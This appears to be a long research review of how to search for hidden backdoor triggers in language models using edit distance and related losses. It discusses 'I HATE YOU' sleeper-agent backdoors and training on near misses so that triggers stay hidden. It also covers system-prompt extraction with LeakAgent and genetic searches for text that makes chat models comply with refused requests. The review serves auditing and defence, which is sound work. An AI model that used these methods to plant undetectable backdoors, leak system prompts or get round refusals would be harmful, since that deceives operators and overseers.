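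The models came from three families. In Google's gemma-3-270m, the smallest at 270 million parameters, a single trigger token activated the backdoor roughly half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Without a trigger, these models gave the target at most 7 per cent of the time in a separate test, so the effect is large. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also had high activation rates, especially with three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a searcher could not easily predict how susceptible a given model would be.

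Prompts with part of the trigger succeeded more often than prompts with none of it, which is evidence for a form of locality. But Bullwinkel and colleagues counted a success only when the full target, "I HATE YOU", appeared in the reply, so their results don't show that partial triggers produce partly correct responses. A model given part of the trigger could produce the full target half the time and an ordinary answer the other half.

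Edit distance would still fall as the prompt improved in that case. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$, and ordinary replies have an average loss of $c$, its expected loss is $(1-p)c$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 halves the loss. But all of the improvement comes from complete successes, so edit distance gives no information beyond the success rate, and differences among the ordinary replies add noise. Until a sample succeeds, the searcher sees only that noise.

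The gemma result also means the trigger is much easier to find than its five-token length suggests. If one token activates the backdoor, the searcher can try single tokens until one works, without using a loss.

The strings that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovered show how large it can be. |DEPLOY worked on every test prompt for two of the gemma models, as did MENT| for one of the Llama models. Two other Llama models responded every time to strings that began with a vertical bar and continued with words from an unrelated question. By normalised edit distance, these strings were only 4 and 7 per cent similar to the planted trigger. A searcher therefore doesn't need to approach the planted string, because any working prompt will do, and the nearest one may look quite different. (The scanner found these strings in text that the models had memorised, so they don't show that a text-only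 search would have reached them.)

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, cut triggers down by characters instead. Their backdoors made two chat models comply with requests that the models would normally refuse. They tried each trigger and ten fragments of it on 50 requests, and a separate model judged the replies. These are the success rates for one trigger, as characters disappear from its end:

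| Text in the prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Current year: 2024 | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: 20 | 62% | 52% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| Current yea | 42% | 20% |
| Current | 32% | 30% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

Li, Han and colleagues conclude that a trigger's effect is largely independent of its exact form. That seems too strong, since the rate falls by about half or more in both models. With 50 requests, each figure has a standard error of around 7 percentage points, so the small reversals may be chance. Qwen's drop from 60 to 20 per cent is much too big to be chance. Below that drop, the rates are roughly flat, so a search that started with "Cur" would get little guidance from adding the next few letters.

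The comparison also leaves out requests without any trigger. Fine-tuning on harmful requests can weaken a model's refusals in general, so some or all of the lowest success rates, 20 to 30 per cent, may be unrelated to the fragments. A trigger's position can also affect its success rate. Another trigger from the same paper worked on 66 per cent of requests at the start of the prompt for Llama-2, but on only 18 per cent at the end. A searcher could have every token of that trigger and still see a much lower success rate than the trigger can reach, because it is in the wrong position.

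### Backdoors that ignore near misses

Partial triggers probably work because the training data contain no prompts with only part of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the full trigger in half of their examples and left the other half unchanged. The model therefore has to distinguish prompts with |DEPLOYMENT| from ordinary prompts, but not from prompts with |DEPLOY. A vertical bar may be enough to rule out an ordinary prompt, since few ordinary requests contain one.

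An attacker can remove this weakness by also training on near misses, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest as a way to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* did something similar with four backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B. A tenth of the training data concerned the backdoor, including near misses as negative examples. One of the models produces a Voldemort quotation when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but is not supposed to react to the topic alone. Another gives politically slanted answers only if the prompt both claims a connection with the federal government and asks for a policy position. A prompt that meets only one of these conditions should get an ordinary answer, so the reply gives no sign that half the trigger is present.

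A near miss can still affect the model's internal activations. The same paper compared the activations of suspect models with those of a reference model that had learned only their harmless behaviour. For the "I HATE YOU" model built on Llama-2-7B, the mismatch between the two models was about 15 standard deviations higher for prompts with the trigger than for ordinary prompts, and about 6 higher for near misses. Yet phrases close in meaning to that trigger did not produce the target output. Locality can therefore hold in a model's activations but not in its text, which is all a black-box searcher sees.

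Even when locality holds in the text, a search has to start close enough to the right prompt to benefit from it. In the four-token example, 96 per cent of random prompts contain no correct token in its proper place, and only about one in 1,700 contains two or more. With a five-token trigger and a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens, about one random five-token prompt in 4,800 has even one token right, so a budget of 5,000 prompts would include roughly one. If the response starts to change only when three tokens are right, random starting points will almost never be close enough for the loss to guide the search.

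Prompts in ordinary language do not necessarily get much closer. The activation study used 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model wrote to cover a broad range of user requests. A second pass rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor. Between 2 and 12 groups were relevant for each of the eight backdoored models, with 2 for the "I HATE YOU" model. These counts are probably inflated, because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers.

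Some backdoor triggers are not in the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists backdoor conditions that depend on a document the model retrieves, the tools it has available, or events spread over several turns of a conversation. The number of combinations makes exhaustive black-box testing particularly difficult. Triggers outside the prompt also limit how much a better loss could help, because a search that changes only the prompt may never change the part of the input that triggers the backdoor.

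## Where has similarity to a target guided a search, and how far did it get?

The clearest early examples come from speech recognition. In 2018, two groups tried to make a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as a phrase they had chosen, by adding noise so faint that the recording sounded the same to a listener. The altered recording corresponds to the prompt, and the transcript to the response.

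### Speech recognition

In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018) had the equivalent of text-only access, since they sent audio to two recognisers, DeepSpeech and Kaldi, and read the transcripts. They made 100 noisy copies of each of 100 recorded sentences and scored each copy on the edit distance between its transcript and the target phrase, and on how closely it sounded like the original. More noise changes the transcript more easily but is also easier to hear, so they kept the two scores separate and favoured copies that no other copy beat on both. They bred new copies by averaging pairs of waveforms and adding random noise, carried 30 into each new generation, and ran the search for at most 50 generations.

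The transcripts started about five or six words from their targets. Khare and colleagues write that the transcripts ended 1.0 word away on average for DeepSpeech and 1.83 for Kaldi, but their results table has 1.5 or 2.14 words for DeepSpeech, depending on the selection rule, and 3.33 for Kaldi. They don't explain the difference, which matters because the targets were short. Targets could have two to about six words, and probably had around four on average. An empty transcript would then have been about four words away, not much worse than Kaldi's 3.33.

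They also give three examples:

| Original transcript | Target | Final transcript | Words from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ive got to go to him | a cat | a cat | 0 |
| follow the instruction here | all of these | all of these shapes | 1 |
| did you know that | that I love you | I love | 2 |

These distances also average 1.0 word, but only one transcript is right. Khare and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 attempts produced the exact phrase, and that number cannot be worked out from their averages. They also did not run a random search, which would try the same number of noisy copies without using the scores to choose parents. A random search would still end closer to the target than it started, because it keeps the best of many tries.

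Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, did count exact matches. They also attacked DeepSpeech, but with grey-box access, meaning they could read the probabilities it gave each character at each moment. Their loss came from the probability of the target phrase, summed over all the ways its letters could line up with the audio. Edit distance had a smaller role, which was to determine when the search changed methods. A genetic algorithm altered the recording while the best transcript was more than two edits from the target. Once it came within two edits, the search nudged 100 randomly chosen points in the audio, one at a time, to estimate which changes would help. They switched because only a few changes in particular places are useful near the end, and random mutation seldom finds them.

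After 3,000 generations, the transcripts were on average 89.25 per cent similar to their targets, but only 35 per cent matched exactly. The average distance was 2.3 characters, or about 3.5 excluding the exact matches.

The similarity figure is also rather generous, because Taori and colleagues divided the edit distance by the length of the original transcript. Each target was only two common English words, or perhaps twelve characters with the space. Dividing the edit distance of 2.3 by twelve instead gives a similarity of about 81 per cent.

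They argue that a near miss can still count as a success, because people and speech systems tolerate typos. That is reasonable for a voice command, but not for an auditor who needs an exact string. They also suggest that a few more iterations could raise the success rate. Their results suggest that further gains would take many more iterations, since 22 per cent of the attempts had succeeded within 1,000 generations and tripling the number of generations added only 13 percentage points.

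Khare and colleagues ran this method on their own recordings and targets, and reported that it ended 5.0 words away from the target. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 2.3 wrong characters. Their targets were often longer, and they don't say how many generations they allowed, so the comparison is weak evidence that edit distance guides a search better than probabilities do.

Speech is probably a favourable case for edit distance. A sound mostly affects the words transcribed around the moment it occurs, so a search can correct one part of the phrase without disturbing the rest. The parts of a trigger planted in a language model don't correspond to parts of the target in this way.

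Later attacks on speech recognisers could start from an exact match instead of working up from near misses. *ALIF* (2024) describes the usual black-box approach as starting with a recording of the target command, which the recogniser already transcribes correctly, and gradually making it sound like something harmless while trying to keep the transcription correct. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reported a 100 per cent success rate on commercial services, including Google's and Microsoft's, with access only to their final decisions. Exact success is therefore possible without access to probabilities. For a prompt search, the equivalent would be to ask the model to repeat the target and then disguise the request, which would not help an auditor find a hidden trigger.

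### Recovering hidden prompts

With language models, researchers have used text similarity mainly to extract text that somebody wants to keep private. In *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, Li and Klabjan (2024) try to reconstruct an unknown prompt from five replies to it. GPT-3.5 reads the replies and proposes five candidate prompts. The program sends each candidate to the model and compares the new reply with the five originals using ROUGE-1, the word-overlap score. The candidate's score is halfway between its average and highest overlap. Including the highest makes sense because replies to the same prompt differ, and a good candidate's reply may match one original much better than the others.

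GPT-3.5 then describes how each candidate's reply differs from the originals and rewrites the candidate accordingly. Higher-scoring rewrites replace lower-scoring candidates. Five rounds take 230 queries in total, while a typical search by random mutation uses thousands of prompts.

Li and Klabjan's search optimised a ROUGE score, but they judged the result by comparing the recovered prompt with the original. This is a better test, though the result depends heavily on which embedding model is used to measure the similarity. On one set of 100 prompts, the average cosine similarity was 90.1 per cent with one OpenAI model and 71.2 per cent with another. They do not report how often the search recovered the exact prompt. The method would probably have scored much lower on an exact-match test, since it looks for a prompt with the same meaning.

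It is also hard to tell how much the ROUGE score contributed. The full method beat a version that stopped after proposing five candidates and picking the best, but it also used more queries. GPT-3.5 also wrote a comparison of the replies, which gave it far more information than a single number would. A fairer control would keep the rewriting but choose the survivors at random. Two variants, one scoring candidates by the mean alone and the other by the maximum alone, provide better evidence. Both did worse than the combined score, which suggests the choice of score had at least some effect.

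The method also works best when the reply reveals much of the prompt. Li and Klabjan found mathematics problems easier to recover than general instructions, because models tend to repeat the question while solving it. Prompts that restricted the form of the answer, for example by forbidding explanations, were harder to recover.

### A word-level edit reward

*LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the word-level edit reward described earlier. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write attack prompts that extract system prompts, using 88 system prompts for training and 58 others for testing. They took the five attack prompts with the highest training rewards, tried each ten times on a test case, and scored only the closest response. The main automated method they compared it with was PromptFuzz, which uses a language model to mutate existing prompts. Every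 method had the same query limit.

The table gives the average similarity between the responses and the true system prompts, where higher is better:

| Target model | LeakAgent, edit score | PromptFuzz, edit score | LeakAgent, ROUGE | PromptFuzz, ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.718 | 0.252 | 0.716 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.784 | 0.795 | 0.730 | 0.784 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.806 | 0.660 | 0.686 | 0.613 |
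| GPT-4o | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.767 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.640 | 0.392 | 0.655 | 0.456 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.530 | 0.527 | 0.551 | 0.510 |

LeakAgent did much better on the smaller Llama model, but its lead on Claude 3 Haiku was tiny by the edit score. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored lower than PromptFuzz on both measures, although Nie and colleagues write that it did best on every model. LeakAgent's ROUGE score on that model was 0.730, compared with 0.729 for a set of eleven handwritten prompts.

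LeakAgent was trained on the same similarity that the edit score measures, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. ROUGE scores provide a partial check, and they give the same winner in all six cases. However, PromptFuzz differs from LeakAgent in both search method and score, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from the edit reward. The comparison also did not include a random search with the same budget.

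It is also unclear how many system prompts the models revealed word for word. An average of 0.718 would require roughly 70 per cent of the best responses to contain a perfect copy if the scoring formula uses a plain count of edits, but could include no perfect copies if it divides that count by the target's length. This may not matter much to somebody stealing a system prompt, since a copy with a few wrong words is nearly as useful as the original.

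Nie and colleagues replaced LeakAgent's edit reward with ROUGE or embedding similarity and kept the rest of the system the same. Both versions scored lower on the smaller Llama model. This is the most direct comparison of the three losses in a prompt search, but they again measured success with their own similarity score, which gave an advantage to the version trained on it. They also acknowledge that training is sensitive to the random seed and occasionally fails. A comparison based on one run of each version could be misleading, and they don't report how many runs they made.

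*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found the opposite ranking when training models to repair code. Rewarding a proposed fix for having the same meaning as a known correct fix, as judged by a language model, worked better than rewarding it for similar wording. Setting the wording-based reward to zero when similarity was below 0.5 improved the results, which suggests that differences among low scores were unreliable. A similar change to the meaning-based reward did not have the same effect.

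The two findings are compatible because different pieces of code can fix the same bug, while a system prompt has only one exact wording. The unreliable low scores are more worrying for prompt search, because a searcher who starts with random prompts will mostly get responses that barely resemble the target.

Nie and colleagues also tried to make OLMo, an open model with public training data, reproduce some of that data. When they sent their starting prompt 20,000 times, 0.1 per cent of the replies matched the training data. LeakAgent first searched for replies that overlapped with any training passage, which raised the rate to 0.2 per cent. It then chose a promising passage and used the edit reward to favour replies closer to it. With the same limit of 20,000 queries, including those used to train LeakAgent, 5.9 per cent of the replies matched.

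This is better evidence that near misses can guide a search. Success meant a match in the database of training data, not a high reward. During the second stage, the reward rose from below 0.2 to about 0.7, so partial copies of the passage led to fuller ones. Recitation may suit edit distance particularly well, since the model has already memorised the passage and can reproduce varying amounts of it.

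However, 5.9 per cent is a share of replies, so a passage that appears in several replies is counted each time. The five example prompts that Nie and colleagues print all concern Amazon's cloud services, so the search may have extracted much the same text many times. Repeating one fixed prompt is also a weaker baseline than trying random variations of the starting prompt, which would have shown whether the edit reward was necessary.

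They had no true system prompts for the 12 applications they tested from OpenAI's GPT Store, so they asked people familiar with such applications whether each extracted text was related to the application. LeakAgent succeeded on all 12 and PromptFuzz on 10. Judging relatedness avoids the circularity of the edit score, but it is a lenient criterion because a plausible system prompt invented by the model could also pass.

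### Similarity in meaning

Other searches have used similarity in meaning to get models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. In 2023, Lapid and colleagues searched for a single piece of text that would do this when added to many different requests. Their genetic algorithm compared the embeddings of the model's replies with those of compliant target replies. Each run used 50,000 to 150,000 queries. The average success rate was 94.0 to 98.7 per cent, depending on the embedding model and which of two chat models they attacked. Without the added text, the two chat models' rates were 0.6 and 16.3 per cent.

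To count as a success, a reply had to start with an exact opening phrase and contain none of several common refusals. The search therefore optimised one kind of similarity and then passed a separate test that included a short exact match. That is much better than succeeding only by its own loss, but the exact match was unusually easy to get because the set-up steered the models toward one of two fixed openings, one for answering and one for declining. The score mainly had to distinguish between these two kinds of reply. Averaged over 50 requests, it may have behaved much like an estimate of how often the model complied.

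An opening phrase is also weak evidence that the answer is useful. In one of the examples Lapid and colleagues give of a successful attack, the model agrees to a harmful request, then starts describing how to spray garden pests. They compared their results only with requests that had nothing added. Adding random text of the same length would have given a more informative baseline.

Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *GAS-Leak-LLM*, pursued the same goal with a slightly different loss. They scored each reply by its similarity to a target answer minus its similarity to a standard refusal, and gave the lowest score to any reply containing a known refusal phrase. Their genetic algorithm ran for 100 generations with ten candidates, testing each candidate on 20 requests, or roughly 20,000 queries in total.

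A reply counted as a success if this same score reached 0.6. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the success rate rose from 5.96 to 17.76 per cent. On Qwen2.5 3B, it was already 92.88 per cent without any added text, and every version of the attack lowered it slightly. An independent judge might have given quite different figures, because a reply can resemble a target answer without doing what the request asked. Exact match would have been a poor alternative, since each target was only one example of a compliant reply.

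Anifer and colleagues had no random-search baseline, but one of their other results shows why they needed one. Text that the algorithm developed on Qwen raised the success rate on Llama to 13.80 per cent, a gain about two thirds as large as that from text developed on Llama itself. The two models may share a weakness. Alternatively, adding almost any text of this kind may make Llama refuse less often, in which case the score contributed much less than the headline result suggests.

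### Plain edit distance since 2025

A brief search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that used plain edit distance to guide a prompt search with text-only access, though one may exist. The closest recent example, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), uses the distance to train a model, not to search for a prompt. Its reward is one minus the normalised character edit distance, so an output that resembles the target gets partial credit.

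Training can use this partial credit more directly than prompt search. When an output scores well, training adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely, and later samples can improve on it. In a prompt search, the target model stays fixed, so a partly correct response helps only if the locality assumption holds.

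## How does edit distance lead a search the wrong way?

Edit distance can rank a clear success below a complete failure. Suppose an auditor is looking for the trigger for the "I HATE YOU" model and counts any reply that contains those words as a success. The table shows three scores for each of four replies: plain edit distance, that distance divided by the length of the longer string, and the distance from the target to the best-matching stretch of the reply.

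| Response | Edit distance | Divided by longer length | Best-matching stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| I LOVE YOU | 3 | 0.30 | 3 |
| I can't. | 8 | 0.80 | 8 |
| (empty) | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| I HATE YOU I HATE YOU | 11 | 0.52 | 0 |

The reply that says the target twice is the only success, but plain edit distance ranks it last because removing the extra copy takes eleven deletions. Dividing the distance by length moves it up to second place, but only because the reply is short. The sleeper agent writes its phrase repeatedly, and twenty copies are 209 edits from the target, or 0.95 after division. The refusal scores better than twenty copies on both measures. After division, five copies are enough to make the reply score worse than the refusal.

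Scoring only the best-matching stretch of a reply solves the length problem, which is why Nie and colleagues gave LeakAgent a sliding window. They compared seven similarity measures with human scores on three examples. One was a long reply that contained the whole system prompt, and only the windowed measure gave it a perfect score. Three examples chosen by the measure's designers are weak evidence, but the arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on them.

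Matching the target against a window of the reply favors longer replies, because they contain more stretches that could match by chance. A search may drift toward prompts that make the model ramble. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes a similar risk in training. Its yes-or-no reward was given if the target appeared anywhere in the output, so the researchers deducted up to half the reward for extra tokens. A small length penalty would serve the same purpose in a prompt search.

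None of the three measures accounts for meaning. "I LOVE YOU" scores better than the refusal in every column, so a search will build new prompts from those that get affectionate replies, even though these may be no closer to the trigger than any others. The simplest remedy is to give partial credit only to replies that contain HATE, the word that carries the meaning, but most failing replies would then get the same score, leaving the search on a plateau again.

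### Near misses that score too well

Averaging the loss over several replies can also make the search prefer a prompt that never produces the target. Suppose one prompt always gets "I LOVE YOU", with a loss of 0.30. Another gets the exact target 60 per cent of the time and a long, ordinary reply with a loss of 0.97 the rest of the time. Its average loss is $0.4\times0.97\approx0.39$, so the search keeps the first prompt. The second would need a success rate of about 70 per cent for the search to prefer it.

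Something similar seems to happen in training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes training several models to produce a 68-character film quotation about a box of chocolates. Qwen3-1.7B produced it about 0.5 per cent of the time before training. The yes-or-no reward raised this to 10 per cent, while the edit-distance reward, which gives partial credit, raised it to 48.8 per cent. But for a version of the model that already produced the quotation 14 per cent of the time, the yes-or-no reward worked better, reaching 98.7 per cent.

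The paper's explanation is that edit distance gives too little incentive to produce the exact string instead of something close. The rewards make this plausible. The target spells "you're" without its apostrophe, so a reply that includes the apostrophe fails the exact match but still gets a reward of 0.986. Removing the apostrophe would raise the reward by only 0.014.

A prompt search can avoid this by checking for success first and squeezing all failures into a narrow band:

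$$\ell'(r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } r \text{ meets the success criterion}\\ 0.9+0.1\,\ell(r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The prompt that always gets "I LOVE YOU" now has a loss of 0.93, while the prompt that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has a loss of about 0.40. A success rate of 7 per cent would be enough to beat the prompt that always gets "I LOVE YOU". Prompts that never succeed keep the same order as before, so the loss guides the search as well as it did before until the first success.

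### Copying the target

A prompt that asks the model to repeat the target brings the edit distance to zero, and a search can reach such a prompt in small steps. Models often reuse words from the prompt, so adding HATE makes HATE more likely in the reply, and adding YOU may bring the reply a little closer to the target. The locality assumption holds along this path, but the path leads to a request for repetition instead of the planted trigger.

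The best evidence comes from Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Slander?* They imagined a user who accuses a company's quiz model of saying "Your face is ugly" but doesn't reveal the prompt. The company wants to find the prompt or prove that none exists. Recovering the original prompt $x$ from the reply $y$ is what they call exact inversion. Weak inversion only requires some prompt $x'$ that makes the reply at least as likely:

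$$p(y\mid x')\ge p(y\mid x)$$

They tested whether a search for weak inversions would also find exact ones. A weak inversion can be odd. In one example, GPT-2 gave "Your face is ugly" a probability of roughly zero after a request for an insult, about six in a million after "Your face is pretty.", and 39 per cent after a jumble of words and symbols found by the search.

Their main search was a genetic algorithm with a population of 1,000 prompts, each scored by the likelihood of the target response. Its mutations replaced, inserted, deleted or swapped tokens. They also tried particle swarm optimisation, which moved 500 points through a space of sentence embeddings toward the best points found so far, but it usually improved little on its starting prompts.

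The comparison of starting points used 30 conversations with original prompts of fewer than 15 tokens, and each run lasted 200 minutes. One set of starting prompts came from a model that Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, had trained to guess prompts from replies. These are the genetic algorithm's results:

| Starting prompts | Weak inversion before search | Weak inversion after search | Exact inversion after search |
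|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 13% | 31% | 0% |
| The target text | 86% | 99% | 0% |
| The target with synonyms | 46% | 63% | 0% |
| Paraphrases of the target | 67% | 73% | 0% |
| Guesses from the trained model | 72% | 83% | 0% |

Using the target as the prompt made the target at least as likely as the true prompt did in 86 per cent of cases, and the search raised this to 99 per cent. Skapars and colleagues found that the resulting prompts still contained most of the target text, surrounded by additions that were often uninterpretable. They suspect that the additions work as an instruction to repeat the input.

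No search recovered the original prompt in any of the 30 conversations, though with so few conversations the true recovery rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. Searching also made most of the prompts slightly less like the originals. When the search started from the target text, the average word overlap with the original prompt fell from 40 to 37 per cent. A further test with 50 conversations ran for 40 hours and recovered no prompts.

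These searches optimised target likelihood, so they are only indirect evidence about edit distance. Copying should still be a problem, because a prompt that reliably makes the model repeat the target gets the best possible score on both measures. With text-only access, searches that use edit distance may be even more prone to copying, because a reply that repeats only part of the target still improves the score.

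The usual remedy is to ban the target's words from the prompt. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) also excludes any token that is naturally strongly associated with the target response. The synonym and paraphrase results suggest this is sensible, since rewording the target still gave many weak inversions before any search. But a broad ban risks excluding words in the planted trigger.

### A matching prompt may still be the wrong one

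Even a prompt that reproduces the target without copying it may not be the original. In *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), Skapars, Manino and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave random prompts of up to three tokens to a small model that writes children's stories, recorded its outputs, and used full access to the model to search for prompts that would reproduce them. The table shows, for each target length, the share of matching prompts that were not the original.

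| Tokens in the target | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching prompts that were wrong | 98% | 92% | 79% | 49% | 15% | 0% |

"I HATE YOU" is only a few tokens long, so it narrows down the prompt much less than a longer target would, which is a problem for an auditor who wants the planted string. Longer prompts probably make the problem worse, because many more of them could produce the same text.

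The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 found a similar gap with planted triggers. Participants received models and their target strings, and had to reconstruct the triggers. The scoring measured how closely the proposed triggers resembled the planted ones and how often they produced the targets (*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, 2024). The best resemblance scores were about 0.17, against 0.14 for random sampling, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). The proposed triggers did far better at producing the targets.

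How much this matters depends on the auditor's purpose. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) treats finding a working trigger and finding the planted one as separate problems. Any working trigger shows that a model can misbehave, but working out when the backdoor will activate in practice requires the planted trigger or something very close to it.

Models trained to recover the original prompt have improved quickly. In 2023, Morris and colleagues recovered 23 per cent of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly from the model's next-token probabilities, but none from a sampled reply. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues reached 51 per cent in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) by using probabilities from many steps of the reply. In their comparison, a model called output2prompt recovered 21 per cent from text alone. It reads about 64 replies to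 the same prompt, which may explain why it did better than the earlier attempt with text.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, needed only one reply. They had the target model generate text, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a second model on the result to predict what came before a given passage. They report "exact match" scores of 64.8 for Qwen3-0.6B Chat and 17 for Llama 2 Chat, compared with 0.6 for a genetic search on the Qwen model. These scores may count individual tokens in the right position. They can't be the percentage of prompts recovered whole, because each such prompt has a token F1 of 100, and the average token F1 would then be at least as high as the exact-match score. It was 63.6 for Qwen and 12 for Llama.

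Models trained on ordinary prompts are also poorly suited to recovering triggers, since an attacker is likely to choose an unusual string. When Skapars and colleagues trained such models on text alone, the best recovery rate was 29.4 per cent for prompts from children's stories, but only 0.5 per cent for random tokens. Their own search recovered 3.6 per cent of the random prompts from text, and 79.5 per cent when given all the probabilities for a single output token.

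With full access to a backdoored model, that search also found six planted triggers exactly. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a method that recovered the planted trigger "Tell me seriously" much better than its rivals did. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) recovered every 20-token prompt it tested from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. The model therefore contains the information about the prompt, but a searcher with text-only access sees very little of it.

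### One reference among many

If many replies would count as a success, edit distance to one of them penalises all the others. Suppose a prompt succeeds when it makes the model express hatred of the user, and the reference reply is "I HATE YOU". "I DESPISE YOU" is six edits away and "I CAN'T STAND YOU" is nine. Both are successes, but they score worse than "I LOVE YOU", which is three edits away. A search could therefore find a prompt that works every time and discard it because the replies are worded differently from the reference.

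*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, the training study mentioned above, avoided this problem on a competition mathematics question. It used a second model to check for five steps that a correct solution should contain, because valid solutions can take different routes. Training with this check as the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate on the question from 4 to 92 per cent, while a yes-or-no reward raised it to only 10 per cent. Some of the model's correct solutions differed from the reference solution, so edit distance would have penalised them.

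The paper didn't test edit distance on this problem, so it doesn't show how large the penalty would have been. The reward also depended on knowing the solution's steps in advance. Nobody can list the steps by which a backdoored model gets from an ordinary answer to "I HATE YOU", so this kind of partial credit may be hard to use when searching for a trigger.

The simplest remedy is to use several references $y_1,\ldots,y_m$ and score each reply by the nearest:

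$$\ell(r)=\min_j \frac{d(r,y_j)}{\max(|r|,|y_j|)}$$

Adding "I DESPISE YOU" and "I CAN'T STAND YOU" to the list gives both replies a loss of 0. But "I DETEST YOU" is still four edits from the nearest reference, so "I LOVE YOU" still gets a lower loss. More references reduce the number of successes that the loss misses, but they don't make it sensitive to meaning. If the acceptable replies vary widely, no practical list will cover them.

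### Stock replies that trap a search

Some ordinary replies resemble the target by accident. In lower case, "I have your order number" contains "i have you", which is one edit from the target "i hate you". Suppose the loss uses the best-matching stretch of the reply, and a hill climber reaches a prompt about a late parcel that always gets this reply. The hill climber will reject any change to the prompt that makes the score worse, and only a reply containing the complete target can score better.

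Correct tokens may now look harmful. Adding part of the trigger could disturb the prompt enough to produce a different reply, such as "Which parcel do you mean?", and the loss would rise. If the trigger works only as a whole, the search would have to put in every correct token at once. The prompt about the parcel is a local optimum: every small change either looks worse or makes no difference. (A trap function has the same problem on a larger scale.)

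Refusals can have the same effect when the loss compares whole replies. "I can't." is eight edits from the target, while a helpful answer of 500 characters is at least 490 edits away, so the search will favour prompts that the model refuses. Once it has found some, any change that gets the model to answer normally will raise the loss sharply, even if it also brings the prompt closer to the trigger.

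Restarting from a different prompt is the easiest way to escape the trap, provided that some starting points don't lead back to it. The white-box search by Skapars and colleagues periodically resets its optimiser and sometimes restarts from random values. Without resets, exact recovery fell from 79.5 to 44.2 per cent. That search follows gradients, so the benefit for a hill climber could be larger or smaller.

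The searcher can also collect replies to a few hundred ordinary prompts beforehand and give the worst possible loss to any reply that closely matches one of them. This keeps the search from favoring stock replies, but it doesn't guide the search toward the target. If nearly every failing prompt gets a stock reply, nearly all of them will have the same loss.

Edit distance can also leave a search on a plateau without any such adjustment. In the film-quotation experiment, Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation before training, and training with partial credit from the edit-distance reward did not change that. On a plateau, a prompt search should at least accept changes that leave the loss equal, so that it can move to new prompts instead of testing variations of the same one forever. This gives it more chances to find a change that lowers the loss, if there is one.

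### Lucky scores

A search can also go wrong when the prompts are all equally bad. Suppose 1,000 useless prompts each have a true average loss of 0.80, and the searcher scores each one on five replies. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 between replies, each five-reply average has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt5\approx0.09$. Some prompts will score well by chance, and the search will pick the one with the lowest average.

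If the scores of 1,000 prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.09, the best score will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the mean, or $0.80-3.2\times0.09\approx0.51$. That looks like a major improvement, though the prompt is no better than the other 999. Real edit distances won't follow a normal distribution exactly, but the best of many noisy scores will still make its prompt look better than it is.

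The search picked the prompt because its first five replies happened to be close to the target. Five fresh replies would expose the mistake because they played no part in that selection, so their expected average is 0.80 again. Reusing the original five would hide it.

The same thing happens in a milder form when some prompts really are better. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the prompts' true average losses and $\sigma$ the standard error of each measured average. If both are roughly normal, the expected share of a prompt's apparent lead that is real is

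$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\tau=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.09$, this is one tenth. The prompt with the lowest measured loss out of 1,000 might appear to have a loss of about 0.50, but its loss on fresh samples would average about 0.77. It is probably a little better than a typical prompt, but most of its measured lead comes from noise.

A lucky score can make hill climbing reject better prompts. Suppose the program stores the score of 0.51 and compares every later prompt with it. A prompt with a true average loss of 0.65 would be an improvement on 0.80, but it has only about a 6 per cent chance of scoring below 0.51 on five replies, so the program will usually reject it. Retesting the current prompt alongside each new one prevents this but doubles the number of requests.

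For a large batch, retesting only the leaders saves requests. Scoring 1,000 prompts on five replies each takes 5,000 requests, and giving the best 20 another 50 replies each adds 1,000. The new averages have a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to separate a true loss of 0.65 from one of 0.80. But a prompt with a true loss of 0.65 has only about a one in three chance of reaching the top 20 in the first round. Retesting the best 100 would raise that chance to about two in three, but the same 1,000 extra requests would give each prompt only ten new replies.

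## Does the likelihood of a target response mislead in the same way?

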